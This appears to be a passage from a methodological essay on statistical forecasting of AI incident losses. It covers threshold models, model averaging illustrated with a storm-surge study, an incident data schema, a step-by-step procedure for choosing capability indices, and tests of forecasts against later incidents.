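**Separate indices for count and severity.** An analyst can use deployment to explain how many incidents occur and capability to explain how large they are. With a fixed threshold, the likelihood is the probability of the counts multiplied by the probability of the sizes, so the analyst can fit the two equations separately. Each equation has only one covariate, so the correlation between deployment and capability does not widen the standard errors. The choice of index for each equation depends on a causal argument, and for faults that reach many users at once, deployment belongs in the severity equation too. Wong and colleagues compared threshold models for tide gauges and favoured the one in which the rate and scale vary and the shape stays constant.

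**Averaging over models.** The forecast becomes a weighted average:

P(loss > y) = w1·P1(loss > y) + w2·P2(loss > y) + …

Each weight w is proportional to the weight the analyst gave that model beforehand, multiplied by how probable the model makes the data. Wong (2018), in *An Integration and Assessment of Multiple Covariates of Nonstationary Storm Surge Statistical Behavior*, used weights of this kind to compare 13 models of storm surges at Norfolk, Virginia, one stationary and three for each of four covariates. The stationary model got a weight of 0.23. The combined weights for each covariate's models were 0.21 for time and 0.19 each for temperature, sea level and an air-pressure index. The 86 years of data did not clearly favour any covariate, but the choice still affected the forecasts for 2065, in which the surge height with a 1% yearly chance ranged from 2.16 to 2.37 metres.

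Wong takes the stationary model's weight of only 23% as evidence that non-stationarity matters. However, all 13 models started with equal weight, so the stationary model started with only 8%. If the stationary model and each of the four covariates had started with 20%, the same data would have given the stationary model a weight of about 47%.

If the indices have risen together, AI incident data will likewise leave the final weights close to the starting ones. In the two-index example, changing the weights from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of the slower index lowers the forecast rise from 6.4-fold to 2.7-fold. The analyst should therefore justify the starting weights with causal arguments and show each index's forecast alongside the average.

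### A procedure for choosing

The data table needs one row per incident, with linked records grouped by cause.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Loss | Amount or range, and whether it is final |
| Dates | When the harm began and when someone reported it |
| System | Developer and version, or several possible versions with a probability for each |
| Indices | Each candidate's value, standard error and release, plus the best model's value on that date |
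| Use | Autonomy, permissions, safeguards, stakes and the number of people one fault could reach |
| Domain | The kind of harm, such as fraud or data loss |
| Source | Who reported the incident, and the smallest loss they would report |

Costa points out that a benchmark result also depends on the prompting or agent software, the computing budget and the scoring method, so the table should include these where the index's publisher gives them. A second table should list the amount of use in each quarter, for the equation that predicts the incident count.

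The analyst can then proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at the losses, list the candidate indices. For each, state why it should affect severity, the expected sign of β1, and whether the model will use the index or its logarithm.
2. Fix the loss threshold, the release of each index, the starting weights and the scoring rule.
3. Fit the stationary model and one model per index to the same incidents. Likelihoods from different sets of incidents are not comparable, so average over plausible values where an index is missing.
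4. Refit each model with F and L, correct for errors in the index, and see whether the effect remains among systems in use on the same date.
5. Go through the record in order. Fit each model to the incidents up to a given date, score its predictions for the next six months, then move the date forward and repeat.
6. Leave out each incident in turn, then each AI system, and see whether the ranking changes.
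7. Keep every index that is still in contention, and publish its forecast with a date.

Steps 5 and 6 adapt Epoch AI's method for comparing growth curves for AI progress. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance and kept a curve in contention if it beat the overall leader in at least 5% of the runs with some data left out. With a few dozen losses, several indices will probably remain in contention.

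### The test on later incidents

The deciding test uses losses that occur after the analyst has published the forecasts. For each new exceedance, the analyst divides the probability density of a loss of that size under model A by its density under model B and takes the natural logarithm, then adds up the results. A total of 3 means the new losses were about 20 times as probable under model A as under model B.

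In the example of the two indices, the models' values of log σ move apart by 0.45 a year. Reaching a total of 3 in favour of the correct model would take about 60 exceedances on average at the gap reached after one year, and about 15 at the gap reached after two. If 25 exceedances occurred each year, the running total would reach 3 after about 23 months. These figures assume that the analyst knows every parameter, so a real test would take longer.

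The analyst should calculate the score twice, once with the index values that occurred, to test whether the index explains severity, and once with the values forecast at the start, to test whether the model would have helped an insurer set prices. The two scores can differ a lot because forecasts of an index are uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives an average date of September 2028 for reaching a one-month time horizon if ability follows a straight-line trend, and November 2027 if it follows a curve that fits the past data equally well.

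Losses also take time to settle, so the analyst should set the closing date for claims in advance. The analyst should also apply the same reporting threshold to old and new incidents. If the indices keep rising in step, their forecasts will be nearly the same and the total will stay near zero however many incidents occur. The choice of index will then matter little until one of them changes pace.
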